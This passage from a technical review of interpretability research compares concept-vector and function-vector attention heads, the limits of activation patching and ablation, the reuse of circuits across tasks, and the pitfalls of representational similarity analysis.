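Another test mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as *muerto* (dead) for *vivo* (alive). The vector seems to make the model give an antonym, while the prompt determines the language.

To measure consistency, the researchers used KL divergence to compare the model's full set of next-token probabilities after steering with matching and non-matching vectors. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It was lower for concept vectors. This measure favours weak vectors, because two vectors that barely change the model's output produce nearly identical probabilities. Weakness can't explain the "salty" example, where the concept vectors had large effects, but it may account for some of the average difference.

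The researchers selected α and the number of heads for each model using antonym prompts, so the antonym results, including "salty", are a less independent test than those for other concepts. α was 10 for three of the models and 15 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Adding at least ten times a head's usual output shows that later layers can respond to the direction of that output, but not how much they rely on it at its normal strength.

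Results for multiple choice were also worse in the earlier study, where Opiełka and colleagues used only three concept-vector heads, selected using fewer concepts. Antonym vectors of both kinds had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice prompts.

Concept vectors rarely produce the right answer when the prompt contains no examples. In the earlier study, function vectors produced the right answer on 50% of these zero-shot prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. Zero-shot effects were again minimal in the 2026 experiments. Concept vectors can apparently strengthen a concept that the prompt already suggests, but they can't start the task on their own.

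### From different heads to different mechanisms

Opiełka and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that the small overlap between the rankings suggests different underlying mechanisms. On their conference poster, they go further and call the abstract representations "mechanistically separate" from the causal ones. Whether different heads imply separate mechanisms depends on what a low patching score means.

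Because the patching test restores one head at a time, it finds heads that can bring back the answer on their own. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* how this can miss necessary parts of a circuit. If a component C needs correct input from both A and B, restoring only A leaves B corrupted, and the answer doesn't return. Restoring C works because its saved output already reflects correct input from A and B.

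A concept-vector head could be in the position of A. Suppose it detects that the examples are antonyms, and a later function-vector head combines this with information about the format. Patching in the function-vector head's output from an intact prompt would restore the answer, because that output already includes what the concept-vector head detected. Patching in only the concept-vector head's output might have no effect. Only the function-vector head would then have a high causal score, even though the two heads are successive steps of one mechanism.

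This is close to the first of two explanations proposed by Opiełka and colleagues, that concept-vector heads detect the task and function-vector heads carry it out. The second is that the concept-vector heads form a backup circuit, which runs independently and normally has little effect on the answer. They support the second explanation with the low patching scores and the similar layers of the two groups, which suggest that the groups might work in parallel.

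Neither observation is strong evidence against the first explanation. The detection account could also produce low patching scores. Heads in the same layer can't pass information to each other, but heads one layer apart can, and sets of heads with a similar average depth can easily include heads in different layers.

The models' mistakes are also consistent with both explanations. In the earlier study, Opiełka and colleagues compared 168 open-ended prompts that a model answered correctly with 132 that it got wrong. Concept vectors could represent the right concept even when the answer was wrong. This could mean that the model recognised the task but failed to find the right word, or that the concept vectors had no part in producing the answer.

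The earlier study tested the concepts "previous" and "next" on familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and on arbitrary arrangements of words or letters. No head scored above 0.16 for these concepts, while the best head for antonym, category and translation reached 0.75. Llama 3.1 70B still got 98% of the list items right, and 62% of the arbitrary ones. A model can therefore do well on a concept in at least one format without any head that strongly groups the concept's prompts across formats, though cosine similarity could miss a nonlinear representation.

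Each ranking may also combine more than one mechanism. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into writers, which support the answer, and cancellers, which oppose it, so two heads in the same ranking can have opposite effects. Heads in different rankings can also work together. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies lexical task heads, which also produce task representations but are largely distinct from the function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

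*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* also provides evidence that concept-ranked heads matter in some tasks. In all 17 models it tested on pattern completion, removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by disrupting the concept-vector heads on intact prompts and recording the function-vector heads' outputs. If the concept-vector heads detect the task for the function-vector heads, those outputs should change and accuracy should fall. If the concept-vector heads are only a backup, disrupting them should make little difference until the function-vector heads are also disabled.

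## What happens when the selected heads are removed

Concept-vector heads had little causal effect under patching. A more direct test of whether a model needs them is to remove them and measure how often it still answers correctly. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, using 17 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, most of them versions of Llama or Qwen.

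The task is to complete a pattern. Given "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", the model should answer "risk", because the sequence follows the pattern AAABAAAB. There are eight patterns, and each prompt starts with three solved examples that use the same pattern with different words. The patterns are a task variable, like ABA and ABB.

### Three scores for every head

The concept score uses RSA to measure how strongly the representations group by pattern. The researchers computed it on 1,200 prompts, 25 for each combination of pattern, vocabulary (English words, German words or symbols) and format (open-ended or multiple choice). The hypothesis matrix marks pairs of prompts that share a pattern, whatever their vocabulary or format. With eight equally common patterns, the score can't go much above 0.57.

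To compute the patching score, the researchers destroyed the pattern in each prompt by redrawing the first part of every sequence at random. They then replaced one head's output at the end of the prompt with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The top-ranked heads are the function-vector heads. The researchers used full patching for the initial Llama 3.1 70B analysis and estimated the gains from gradients elsewhere to save computation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two methods had 19 of their top 20 heads in common.

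The brain score is also an RSA score, but it compares an attention head's outputs with human brain activity instead of the hypothesis. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, recorded EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) while 25 people solved the same patterns with icons instead of words. The 2026 study used the signal from the front of the scalp during the 600 milliseconds after a person's gaze settled on an icon. Averaging this signal by pattern gives 28 distances between the eight patterns. An attention head's brain score is the correlation between these distances and the distances between its own average outputs for the same patterns.

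The EEG data are a noisy target. When the 2025 study compared them with whole layers of eight models, the correlations were only about 0.17 to 0.25, and none was significant in a permutation test. Llama 3.1 70B also has 5,120 heads, so some will match 28 distances well by chance.

The correlation between brain scores and patching scores averaged only 0.017 across the 17 models. The correlation between brain scores and concept scores varied from −0.20 to 0.33. This brain measure is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter, but brain-like representations may still be useful to the model, because noise in the EEG would weaken both correlations.

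### Removing heads from the top of each list

The researchers removed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring, and tested the model on 200 English multiple-choice questions at each stage. To remove a head, they set its output vector to zero at every token, before the output matrix mixes it with the others. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, warns that a natural way to write the code zeroes part of the layer's mixed output instead, which doesn't remove any single head.

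Removing enough heads will damage any model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B did little harm to its performance on a range of tasks. But when Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues removed 800 random heads from the 70B model, accuracy fell from 71.5% to below 50%. They therefore compared the effect of removing heads in each ranking's order with the average effect of removing the same number in five random orders.

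| Ranking | Largest extra loss over random (points) | Share of heads removed at that point | Models where removal hurt more than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | 42.6 | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Concept | 20.7 | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Brain | 12.8 | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

The losses are averages across models. The last column uses each model's average over the first 30% of heads removed. Function-vector heads matter most. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the top 125 lowered accuracy to below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, and removing 800 reduced it to zero.

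Concept-ranked removal did about half as much extra damage at its peak, but it did more damage than random removal in all 17 models. Many of these models are variants of one another, so they are not 17 independent tests.

The peaks are a rough measure of importance because the extra loss can't exceed the accuracy that a model keeps after random removal, so it has to shrink once random removal also breaks the model. Some models also had little accuracy to lose. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, got only 29.5% of the questions right with all its heads in place. Huang therefore recommends a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer, taken where it can still fall.

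### Why patching can miss heads that removal finds

Opiełka and colleagues checked whether they had missed the concept-vector heads because they patched within one format. When they patched between formats in Llama 3.1 70B, the five heads with the largest effects never included any of the top five concept-vector heads.

The removal results don't contradict this. Patching measures whether a head's output can restore a lost answer, while ablation measures what the model loses without that output. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that needs input from both A and B, patching can miss A, but removing A breaks the computation. If the component needs only one of them, patching in either restores the answer, but removing either alone does no harm.

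In the second case, removing both would do harm, which cumulative removal can detect. Models can also compensate for a missing part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70% of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that compensation for individual heads was also common but imperfect. Removing hundreds of heads can also remove the parts that would have compensated.

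Another difference is that the patching score covers only a head's output at the end of the prompt, whereas ablation removes its output throughout the prompt. A head that acts at earlier tokens, as the symbol abstraction heads do, could therefore have no patching score even if removing it would hurt performance.

Zero ablation removes even the part of a head's output that is the same in every prompt. Patching ignores that part because it doesn't differ between intact and corrupted prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) therefore treats zero ablation as a test of how sensitive a model is to losing heads, rather than a faithful estimate of their usual effect. Mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, would avoid this problem. The choice made little difference in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, where removing five heads important for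 maths problems reduced performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. The choice could matter more when hundreds of heads are removed.

Finally, the tasks differ in where the answer comes from. To complete an antonym prompt, a model has to recall a word that may not appear in the prompt. In the pattern task, the answer is always in the sequence, and the pattern determines which word to copy. Heads that represent the pattern may therefore have a more direct role in finding the answer than heads that represent "antonym".

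### What the removal results leave open

The results show that heads selected by concept score are more important than random ones. The number of heads removed can't explain the extra damage, since the random sets were the same size.

It is less clear which of the concept-ranked heads caused the loss. At the point of greatest average loss, the ablation would have removed about 1,000 heads from Llama 3.1 70B. Many of these could be function-vector heads, since the two lists overlapped more than expected by chance on the word tasks. Removing only the concept-ranked heads with low patching scores would test this.

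The results don't show whether concept-vector heads detect the pattern for other heads or are only a backup, because a set of 1,000 heads could include both the backup and much of the main circuit. The effect of the task also can't be separated from the effect of the method, because Opiełka and colleagues did not remove the heads on their word tasks.

The damage from removing a head doesn't show what the head contributed. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) removed five heads from Qwen 2.5 7B, which impaired its arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But when Quirke moved that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, while a control patch that kept the operation the same raised it by 1.34. The head's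 output therefore didn't carry a specific instruction to add.

A model may also need such heads only when it answers immediately, as in the pattern experiment. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) used RSA on models that process images and text, and found that early layers grouped images by their objects and late layers by an abstract relation. They then used patching to locate "relational heads". Removing these heads hurt performance on a separate set of visual puzzles more than removing random heads did. However, when the models reasoned step by step on the original task, they reached the relational answer without relying on those heads.

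### Depth as an alternative explanation

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues also looked at what the heads with the highest brain scores attend to. Of the top 20 in Llama 3.1 70B, seven formed a group that attended mainly to repeated words, such as the second "hat", and nine formed another that favoured the word that appears only once, such as "risk". The researchers called these repetition heads and novelty heads. They then ranked every head in all 17 models by how closely it resembled each attention profile and repeated the removals.

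Removing heads ranked by repetition lowered scores by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads. Removing heads ranked by novelty was never more than 0.3 points worse than random removal and was usually less harmful. Yet in every model, it was the novelty heads whose attention shifted between patterns in a similar way to human gaze, with an average correlation of 0.37.

Removing the 800 top-ranked novelty heads from Llama 3.1 70B lowered performance by 8 points, but removing only 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers as the repetition heads lowered it by 15. A head's depth can evidently matter as much as its attention profile, which complicates the comparison with random heads.

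This also affects the concept ranking, because the random sets matched the number of heads removed but not their layers. The 150 heads with the highest concept scores lie in layers 22 to 39 of the model's 80, so some of the extra damage from removing them may be due to their position in the middle of the network. Huang controlled for this in a model with 144 heads, where the five selected heads had larger effects on held-out data than both random heads and random heads matched by layer, across 1,000 draws.

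### Testing a supposed chain of heads

In Llama 3.1 70B, the repetition heads looked like a source of the pattern information in the concept-vector heads. Across all heads, resemblance to the repetition profile correlated with the concept score at 0.45. The 130 strongest repetition heads had a median layer of 28, compared with 33 for the top 150 concept-vector heads, and only nine heads were in both sets. Perhaps the repetition heads located the repeated words, and the concept-vector heads used this information to identify the pattern.

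If so, removing the repetition heads should disrupt how later layers represent the pattern. The researchers removed all 130 and recorded the outputs of 73 concept-vector heads from layer 34 onwards. For each head, they correlated the distances among multiple-choice prompts with those among open-ended prompts. A high correlation means the head arranges the patterns similarly in both formats. They also trained a classifier to identify the pattern from these heads' outputs before the removal, then applied it unchanged afterwards.

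| Heads removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in RSA score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | −5.5 | +0.026 |
| 25 random heads (average of five sets) | −3.8 | −0.017 |
| 130 novelty heads in similar layers | −15 | −0.060 |

Before any heads were removed, accuracy was 70.5% and the RSA score was 0.401. Removing the repetition heads reduced the number of correct answers by a net 11 out of 200, but the later heads' RSA score didn't fall, and the classifier still identified the pattern every time.

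The classifier alone would be weak evidence, because it also scored 100% after the novelty heads were removed, even though the model lost 15 points of accuracy. The classifier has more information than it needs, so its score can't show a partial loss. The RSA score fell in the other two conditions, so it was somewhat sensitive to damage, and the fact that it didn't fall here is more informative.

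A loss of the measured pattern information therefore can't explain most of the accuracy loss. The repetition heads may help the model find or copy the right word once it has the pattern, though the experiment didn't test this.

The correlated scores and the order of the layers were consistent with repetition heads passing information to concept-vector heads, but also with the two groups responding separately to the same property of the prompt. Attention to repeated words changes with the pattern, so a repetition head's output can group prompts by pattern even if no concept-vector head uses that output.

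The removal shows that the later concept-vector heads can work without these 130 heads. The concept-vector heads might still use them in the intact model, and get the same information elsewhere when they are missing. To check, researchers could replace the repetition heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different pattern. If the concept-vector heads' outputs then moved towards the new pattern, this would show that the two groups are causally connected.

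## Whether circuits found for different tasks are themselves different

Removing a set of heads shows whether a model's performance on a task depends on them, but not whether only that task depends on them. RSA can't show this either, because a circuit's activations can form a separate cluster for each task even when the circuit uses the same components for every task. Each component's outputs for different tasks can lie in different regions of its activation space.

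*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes heavily overlapping circuits for two tasks, IOI and Colored Objects. In Colored Objects, a prompt describes several objects and the model has to give the colour of one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, put the overlap at 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small.

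### Two tasks in the same head

Suppose a head belongs to both circuits and its output has two entries, with these invented values:

| Prompt | Output |
|---|---|
| IOI, answer "Mary" | (2, 1) |
| IOI, answer "John" | (2, −1) |
| Colored Objects, answer "red" | (−2, 1) |
| Colored Objects, answer "blue" | (−2, −1) |

Prompts from the same task are 2 apart and prompts from different tasks are at least 4 apart, so the task hypothesis gets an RSA score of 0.87. If both circuits consisted entirely of heads like this one, they would still be the same circuit, and removing it would impair performance on both tasks. The clusters show that the head's output differs between tasks, but the model could use the head for both.

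Clusters can also appear in heads that neither task needs. IOI prompts contain several names and Colored Objects prompts contain several colours, so almost any head whose output depends on the words will separate the two sets of prompts. This is one reason to compare a circuit's heads with other heads at the same depth.

### Six tasks, five models and two methods

Li and Subramani measured how much circuits differ across six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sections of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3 4B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

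Two automated methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching), were used to find the circuits. Both estimate the effect of patching each component without a separate run for each one. In the main results, each method kept the top-scoring 10% of components for each of 1,000 training examples per task. A task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these per-example circuits.

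Let C_i be the circuit for example i, and S_A the circuit for task A. The study's three main measures are

reuse = average over examples of |C_i ∩ S_A| / |C_i|

specificity gap = accuracy lost on A without S_A − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

Jaccard overlap = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|

Reuse is high if the same components recur from one example to the next. The specificity gap is near zero if removing another task's circuit harms task A as much as removing A's own. Overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The researchers measured accuracy on 200 separate examples per task and removed components by setting their outputs to zero.

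They then repeated the analysis with the individual neurons inside MLP blocks as the units, instead of whole heads and blocks.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component-level circuits were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while two random sets of 10% of the components would overlap by about 0.05. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. An RSA result for a circuit's heads could therefore depend heavily on the method used to select them.

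Neuron-level circuits, by contrast, hardly overlapped between tasks, except for the two closely related ARC sections. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage to that task than removing another task's neurons. But the neurons that recurred across examples made up only a small part of the circuit for any one example.

IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why, using sparse autoencoder features (learned directions that are each active on only a few inputs) as the units. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples had no effect on accuracy, but removing each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.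 Pooling across examples can therefore keep the units that identify the task and discard those that encode the task variable.

### How far the low specificity can be trusted

Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. The Gemma models have only 26 MLP blocks, and each example's circuit had 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are.

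The same imbalance could hide specificity in the ablation results. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, EAP-IG selected all 28 MLP blocks. Removing them all would probably ruin performance on any task, so the specificity gap could be close to zero even if the attention heads in the circuit mattered only for addition. A random control can't correct for this, because Li and Subramani drew their controls from outside the circuit, matching the numbers of heads and MLP blocks, and this circuit leaves no MLP blocks to draw from.

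RelP's gap also varied by model. It averaged 5.4 points but was about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. RelP circuits had less effect on their own tasks than EAP-IG circuits did. Compared with removing a matched random set, removing a RelP circuit lowered accuracy by an extra 11% of the model's original accuracy, against 56% for EAP-IG. Such a small effect leaves little room for a specificity gap.

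A further test gives better evidence of low specificity. Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one task, this time requiring a component to appear in every example's circuit. Removing a task's exclusive components generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again an exception, with exclusive components that accounted for 95% of its own accuracy but only 25% of accuracy on the other tasks. Task-specific components can therefore exist at this level.

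The results also held under mean ablation, where the average gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points. The study didn't include larger models or tasks that take several steps, so the results may not hold for them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming either that circuits will be reused in a new setting or that they won't.

Li and Subramani measured ablation effects and overlap but did not run RSA, so their low specificity gaps don't rule out strong grouping by task inside the shared components. They point out that models can represent more features than they have dimensions, so two tasks that rely on different features in the same head or MLP block must share that component.

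Head 15.18, one of the three attention heads common to all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B, looks like a candidate for this. At the end of the prompt, it gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in IOI. If its output reflects what it attends to, its outputs for these tasks should fall in different regions. Recording them would test this.

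### Different circuits for the same task

Circuits can also differ when the model's computation stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a single copying task in five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed the bands.

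ACDC finds a circuit by testing the connections between a model's components. It replaces what a connection carries with the activation from a corrupted prompt, and discards the connection if the model's output barely changes. Running ACDC on three independent sets of prompts for each condition and model produced 75 circuits.

In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, but circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385. Most of the variation came from repeating the extraction with new prompts, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

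The researchers tested whether the remaining difference mattered by adding the connections specific to one band to those common to all five conditions. The additions improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they did on that band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

Replacing the residual stream at the end of one prompt with that from another made the four larger models give the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement likewise found that band-specific connections worked almost as well on other bands.

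These tests could have missed separate mechanisms, so the researchers trained small transformers to use two known mechanisms, each with its own rule. The models had to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated extractions under one rule. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

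The Pythia results are also a reason for caution in studies of representation. The transfer and replacement tests suggest that the models use the same mechanism for every frequency band, yet a linear classifier could identify the band from the residual stream with a peak accuracy of 59% to 74%, depending on the model, where guessing would give 20%. A researcher who found both this information and different circuits might conclude that the model had a separate mechanism for each band.

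RSA also describes a circuit more coarsely than ACDC does. A head has one output, and therefore one similarity matrix, however many later components read from it. Two circuits with the same heads but different connections would get the same scores if the researcher recorded the heads in the intact model. Makou and colleagues found that the choice of connections affects accuracy, which rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection from the components in their common core instead of only the selected ones.

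### What preserved geometry shows

Makou and colleagues also used CKA to compare the residual stream of each full model with that of the same model restricted to a circuit. The median CKA score was at least 0.98 for models with up to 1 billion parameters and 0.93 for Pythia 1.4B, whose high-frequency bands scored about 0.88. The researchers conclude that the differences between frequency bands were already present in the full model before circuit extraction.

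That conclusion about extraction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the circuit creates the structure on its own, because restricting a model to a circuit leaves other sources of structure in place. In the accuracy tests, the excluded connections carried activations from a corrupted prompt. This prompt kept the first 16 tokens of the original and replaced the five repeated tokens with random ones from the same band, so it still contained most of the original words and all of the information about frequency.

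If the CKA comparison used the same replacements, some of the preserved geometry could have come through connections outside the circuit. Repeating the comparison with random sets of the same number of connections would show how much. If a random set had a CKA of 0.90, the circuit's 0.93 would be much less impressive.

CKA can also stay high when task structure is lost. In the original four-point example, where the format coordinate was ten times as large as the task coordinate, deleting the task coordinate removes all information about the task, yet CKA between the original and altered activations is still above 0.9999. To check whether extraction preserved task structure, a researcher would have to score the task hypothesis separately on the full model and on the restricted one.

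### A combined test

Testing whether a circuit is specific to a task and also organises information by task would require circuits for several tasks. Each circuit would be scored on prompts from every task, and removed while the model performs each one. The test proposed below combines measurements from these studies, but was not carried out in any of them.

The tasks should require the model to do different things, but their prompts should look as similar as possible. Antonym, plural and translation prompts with the same layout would be better than IOI and addition prompts. Each task should also appear in several formats, including different kinds of answer. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, for example, two tasks both require a yes or no answer, so the components they share might combine evidence or might only process the answer.

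Researchers would find each task's circuit with at least two methods and several independent sets of prompts, then keep the components that recur. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions. Researchers would then divide the components into those shared by all the circuits, those exclusive to one task, and those outside every circuit. Each of the first two groups would need a random control group of the same size, with the same types of component at similar depths. Researchers would ideally analyse attention heads separately from MLP blocks, because a circuit that contains almost every MLP block leaves too few for a control.

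On new prompts, each component would get one RSA score for task identity across all tasks, and one for the task variable within each task. With six equally common tasks, the task-identity score can't go much above 0.65. If heads found only in the IOI circuit are specialised for IOI, their within-task scores should show that they group IOI prompts by name but don't group Colored Objects prompts by colour. Heads that copy answers in both tasks should group IOI prompts by name and Colored Objects prompts by colour.

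The researchers would then remove each group of components in turn and measure the effect on every task. They should keep the groups small and, as Huang recommends, measure the effect using the log-probability of the right answer.

Two results would together support the claim that the circuit has specialised parts that organise information for IOI. First, removing the IOI-only heads should harm IOI much more than it harms the other tasks, and more than removing the matched random heads does. Second, the IOI-only heads should group IOI prompts by name more strongly than the random heads do. If removing the IOI-only heads harms every task about equally but the heads still separate the tasks, they are more likely to be shared components that use different regions for different tasks. If they resemble the random heads in both their RSA scores and the effects of removing them, the clusters probably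 reflect the wording of the prompts.

To test whether the model uses the separate regions inside a head, researchers could adapt Li and Webb's intervention on ABA and ABB prompts, since removing the whole head can't show this. On an IOI prompt, they would subtract the head's average IOI output and add its average Colored Objects output. In the invented example, this changes (2, 1) to (−2, 1). The output moves into the other task's region, but the entry that distinguishes the answers stays the same. If the model then gets IOI prompts wrong, the model depends on the region as well as on the head.

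## When matching similarity structure misleads

A head can score well on a task hypothesis even if its outputs follow some other property. Prompts that share a task often share other properties, such as the kind of answer they require or the kind of words they contain, and any of these could produce the same table of similarities.

### When the answer imitates the task

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on toy languages whose hidden structure they knew exactly. In the simplest language, each input has an ID number, a colour and a shape. Two colours and four shapes make eight possible labels, with 100 inputs for each. The input is worded more specifically than the label, so "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". Training rewards only the right label, so it does not directly push the model to treat a red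 circle as more like a red square than like a blue star.

The researchers compared the last layer's activations with two hypothesis matrices. The latent matrix counts the attributes that two inputs share, and the label matrix records only whether they have the same label.

| Pair of inputs | Latent matrix | Label matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Two red circles | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 0 |
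| Red circle, blue star | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, the activations closely followed the latent matrix. This was clear by epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the Pearson correlation peaked near 1 in some models. By epoch 10,000 the match had weakened, and the activations had become more similar to the label matrix. The largest models showed both phases most strongly, so the early grouping was not caused by too little capacity to keep the labels apart.

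The late arrangement is called neural collapse, and theory predicts it for networks trained to near-perfect accuracy on equally common labels. The activations for all inputs with the same label converge on a single vector, and the vectors for different labels end up equally far apart. A linear probe could still read the colour from fully collapsed activations, because each label has only one colour, but red circles would be no closer to red squares than to blue stars.

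Fully collapsed activations would score about 0.71 on the latent matrix. This figure is calculated separately, from the design of the language, in which about one pair in eight shares a label, half share only a colour or only a shape, and the rest share neither. Both matrices give a pair of red circles the highest similarity, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

Zhao and colleagues therefore recomputed the latent score using only pairs with different labels. Collapse makes all those pairs equally similar, so grouping by label can't contribute to the score. The recomputed score still rose early in training and fell later, which confirms that the early activations did group inputs by colour and shape.

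The other two languages are more like natural ones. In the second, the subject and the verb each belong to one of ten classes, and together they determine the class of the object. In the third, nested brackets determine which earlier word sets the category of the next word. Latent structure again appeared early and weakened later, but some of it remained. In the third language, the latent groups were still faintly visible at epoch 10,000, especially in models whose activations had only 8 or 16 entries.

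Zhao and colleagues explain the early phase with a simpler model, which adds up one vector per input feature and scales the sum to a fixed length. Changing the vector for "red" moves every input that contains it. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, the first training step changes the inputs' vectors roughly in proportion to

W(I + m BᵀB)

where W holds the output weights, I is the identity matrix, m is the number of inputs per label, and each entry of BᵀB counts the attributes that two labels share. With many inputs per label, the shared attributes dominate the change. The researchers also prove that the best solution for this model is the fully collapsed one. So a network can group its inputs by a latent property because the inputs overlap and training moves them together, even if the finished network could do the task equally well without that grouping.

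### Scoring the last layers of a circuit

When Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer, the match with the label matrix was generally strongest near the output. In the colour and shape language, latent structure could remain in earlier and middle layers after the last layer had become organised mainly by label. In the other two languages, the upper layers often showed both kinds of structure. The researchers warn against concluding that early layers reflect only latent structure and late layers only labels.

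This matters for IOI because the task variable, the name of the indirect object, is also the answer, so the task and label hypotheses are the same matrix at the final "to". A high score for a Name Mover Head there shows that its output varies with the name the model is about to give, but not that the head represents Mary as the person who receives the drink.

The same problem arises less obviously when tasks call for different kinds of words. For example, translation prompts all call for a French word, and plural prompts all call for a plural noun. A late head that encoded only the language and grammatical form of the next word could separate several tasks without representing any of them.

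The remedy is to choose prompts in which task and answer vary independently. Yang and colleagues did this for roles by using pairs of prompts that shared a role but had different answers. For task identity, a researcher could turn each task into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is 'cold' the opposite of 'hot'?" or "Is 'dogs' the plural of 'dog'?", and make each answer equally common in every task. The task score should then use only pairs of prompts with different answers, which removes the answer label's contribution, as Zhao and colleagues' check does.

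For IOI, the model could choose between lettered options. Mary would be option A in half the prompts where she is the answer and option B in the rest. If a head still grouped these prompts together when the letters differed, it would be representing more than the next token.

Changing the prompt format can also change the circuit. The outputs of the function-vector heads differed sharply between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so a result from multiple-choice IOI may be weak evidence about the heads that Wang and colleagues found on ordinary sentences. In the original task, the indirect object is always the answer, so changing the names cannot separate "the indirect object is Mary" from "the answer is Mary".

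The toy models also saw the same inputs thousands of times, whereas language models usually see most of their training text once. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same change happens in that case. Their results are a reason to score both hypotheses in late layers, but not to assume that a language model's last layers have collapsed. A low task score there wouldn't show that the circuit never grouped prompts by task, since earlier layers may have done so.

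### Different features with the same distances

Two systems can also have matching similarity matrices when they respond to different properties that happen to vary together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues constructed several examples of this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). They later presented a version of the work at an ICLR 2024 workshop as *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*.

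Their simplest example compares a system that measures similarity by straight-line distance with one that measures it by angle. Suppose one group of inputs lies near (1, 5) and another near (5, 1). The groups are far apart by both measures, so both systems keep them separate and their similarity matrices match. Now suppose the systems stay the same but the groups lie near (1, 1) and (5, 5). The groups are still far apart by distance, but they point in the same direction, so the second system treats them as alike and the matrices no longer match.

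The researchers then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on the ordinary photographs and others on copies in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the class. In one version, they placed the pixels close together for classes that the first network represented as similar.

The networks trained on the pixel classified the images perfectly when it was present but performed near chance without it, so they had learned almost nothing else about the photographs. Yet when the pixel positions followed an ordinary network's geometry, the RSA score between a pixel-trained network and the ordinary one was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to that geometry or conflicted with it.

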